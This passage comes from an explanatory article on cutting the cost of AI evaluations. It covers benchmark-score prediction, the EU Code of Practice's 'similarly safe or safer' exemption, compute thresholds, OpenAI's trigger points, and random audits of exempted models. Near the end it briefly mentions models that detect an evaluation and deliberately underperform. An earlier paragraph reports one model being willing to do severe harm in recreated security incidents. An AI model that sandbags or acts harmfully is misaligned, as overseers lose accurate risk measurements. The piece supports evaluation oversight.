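Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar the models were by how often two models got the same questions right and wrong, after allowing for overall accuracy. Most methods that use earlier models had larger errors on models unlike those earlier ones. AIPW also lost much of its advantage on these models. On ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, AIPW with 50 questions did better on average than random sampling with 100, but worse on the least similar models.

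*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) supports the main finding. It repeated the test on seven datasets, fitting each method to weaker models and testing it on the top 30%. A plain random sample beat every learned method except AIPW, whose lead over the random sample was within the margin of error.

### When a few scores are enough

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) also gives evidence that developers could run far fewer benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores for 84 frontier models on 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the possible scores available. They found that two numbers per model capture most of the differences between models. Their method estimates those numbers from the known scores and uses them to predict the rest.

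Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested it on 27 newly released models, using only other models' scores from before each release and the new model's scores on five whole benchmarks. The median error was 4.83 percentage points. This is much more encouraging than the regression's 12.8 points, but the tests differ. Their predictions could draw on those five scores, and a newly released model isn't necessarily better than all earlier ones. Their figure is also a median, so half the errors were larger.

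An error of five points in a predicted score could determine whether a model near a danger threshold gets a full evaluation, even if it may matter little to someone choosing a coding assistant. The public scores also have a selection problem, because popular models and benchmarks are overrepresented. Researchers can check a prediction only where somebody has published the test result. Zeng and Papailiopoulos still see value in running predictable benchmarks, since doing so can show where a model fails and how it handles new kinds of data.

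Capability scores may also be a poor guide to what a model is willing to do. In Anthropic's recreated security incidents, for example, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to do severe harm far more often than the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. A developer who used capability scores to choose models for alignment tests could easily miss a difference like that.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

Some developers follow written rules to decide how much testing a model needs. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is part of a voluntary code that companies can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning risk to society from the most advanced capabilities. Companies that sign must assess these risks before releasing a model, normally with help from independent external evaluators.

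A company can skip the external evaluation of a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. To qualify, the company must not foresee any "materially different systemic risk scenario" for the new model. The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must all be "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model, though the company may disregard small capability gains that don't materially increase the risk. The company must also know of no difference between the models, such as in design or safeguards, that could be expected to materially increase the risk. If the model qualifies, the company also doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety report.

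The reference model doesn't always need to have passed a full assessment. It can qualify if it was on the market before the code was published in July 2025, the company knows enough about it, and there are no other reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. An exemption can therefore rest on a comparison with a model that never received a full assessment.

The benchmark comparison can also miss a real increase in capability. Suppose a new model and the reference model each answer 100 questions, with true success rates of 55% and 50%. If their errors are independent, the new model will still score no higher than the reference about a quarter of the time. Easy benchmarks can also hide an increase, because if the reference already scores 98%, even a much more capable model can gain at most two points. To limit both problems, the code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks and a wide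 safety margin for uncertainty.

Small increases could add up if companies compared each version only with the one before. Ten one-point increases would raise a score by ten points, even if each seemed negligible. The code makes this harder by requiring newer reference models to have completed the full assessment process, but it is unclear whether an assessment with exempted parts counts. A company can avoid the problem by always comparing with the last model that external evaluators tested.

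The European Commission's full *Code of Practice* (2025) also exempts companies from its security commitment for any model less capable than one that anyone can download. This is presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model, but the exemption again depends on measuring capabilities correctly.

### Thresholds and trigger points

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). This threshold is easy to check, but it is only a rough measure of danger. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without major new training runs. A model can therefore become more capable while its training compute hardly changes.

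OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company decides when models need more scrutiny. Before deployment, models go through "scalable evaluations", which measure proxies for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI then weighs these results alongside other evidence, which can include expert red-teaming and "resource-intensive third party evaluations". It may run lighter tests when it updates a model or has reason to believe the model's risk has materially changed.

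The framework also commits OpenAI to deciding every six months whether to update the safety reports for its most capable models. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe under the EU code. OpenAI must judge whether capabilities have changed from an earlier, less thorough assessment, and a mistake in that assessment could prevent the closer review that would correct it.

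Unlike outputs, models may be able to influence their own scores. The EU code's definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming. The code requires companies to minimise this risk in full evaluations, but the lighter tests at trigger points don't have to meet the same standards. OpenAI addresses a related problem by treating the capabilities it finds in one round of testing as a lower bound. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

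### How fixed rules differ from learned filters

People write fixed rules in advance, whereas a learned filter derives its rule from past test results. A few misleading results can make a filter that retrains every week stop selecting a kind of model, but they can't do this to a fixed rule. Outsiders can also read a published rule and challenge it.

Fixed rules, like learned filters, still create bias because the models they exempt get no verdict. Suppose a company exempts eight of its ten updates in a year, and external evaluators find no serious problem in the other two. Their reports would be the same whether none of the exempted updates was dangerous or three were. An exempted model has no chance of external evaluation, so overlap fails just as it does below a filter's threshold. If officials later revise the rule using only those reports, they can repeat its mistakes, though much more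 slowly than a filter that retrains weekly.

### The case for exemptions

Full evaluations take people and time, which are both scarce. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluation methods, so a company that updated its model every month would keep an evaluation team almost permanently busy with one risk. The code even allows companies to go without external evaluators if they search early and can't find qualified ones, but they must then account for the extra uncertainty.

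The regulator also has limited staff. In a statement available with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They had assumed that the rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years.

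Exempting minor updates from full testing lets evaluators spend longer on models with new abilities. This is usually a better use of their time, because repeating every test after a small bug fix would rarely reveal anything. The case for exemption is weaker when an update adds tools or removes safeguards, because these changes can affect what a model does without changing its benchmark scores.

### How to catch a wrong exemption

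A regulator could choose some exempted models at random for full testing. One company may have too few models for this to work well. If it exempts four models, one of them wrongly, testing one at random has a 25% chance of finding the mistake. Pooling models across companies helps. If companies together exempt 60 models, six of them wrongly, testing 12 at random has about a 75% chance of including at least one of the six. The EU code's definition of similarly safe models doesn't require these random checks.

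Companies could also run a small random sample of each expensive test on every model, including those exempted from full testing. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this is safer for new models than predicting their results from those of older models. If a model can complete 10% of the tasks in a dangerous-capability test, 50 randomly chosen tasks have a 99% chance of including at least one that it can complete. The sample can still miss rarer capabilities, since a model that completes none of the 50 tasks might still be able to complete about 6% of the full test.

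Before each full evaluation, the company should record what the scores from the cheap tests predict and whether the model would have qualified for an exemption. Comparing these predictions with the results would show how quickly the predictor becomes unreliable as models improve. To test a predictor on past data, the company should fit it to older models and check it on newer ones. A random split would mix old and new models in both sets and probably make the predictor look more reliable than it is.

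Incident reports can reveal dangerous models regardless of their benchmark scores. Under the EU code, companies must report a model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning about it. If an incident involves an exempted model, the company should recheck every other model it exempted by comparison with the same reference. When a reference model loses its status, the company has six months under the code to find another one or complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped. During those six months, people could keep using a model whose exemption no longer has a valid basis, and the company may replace the model before anyone fully tests it.
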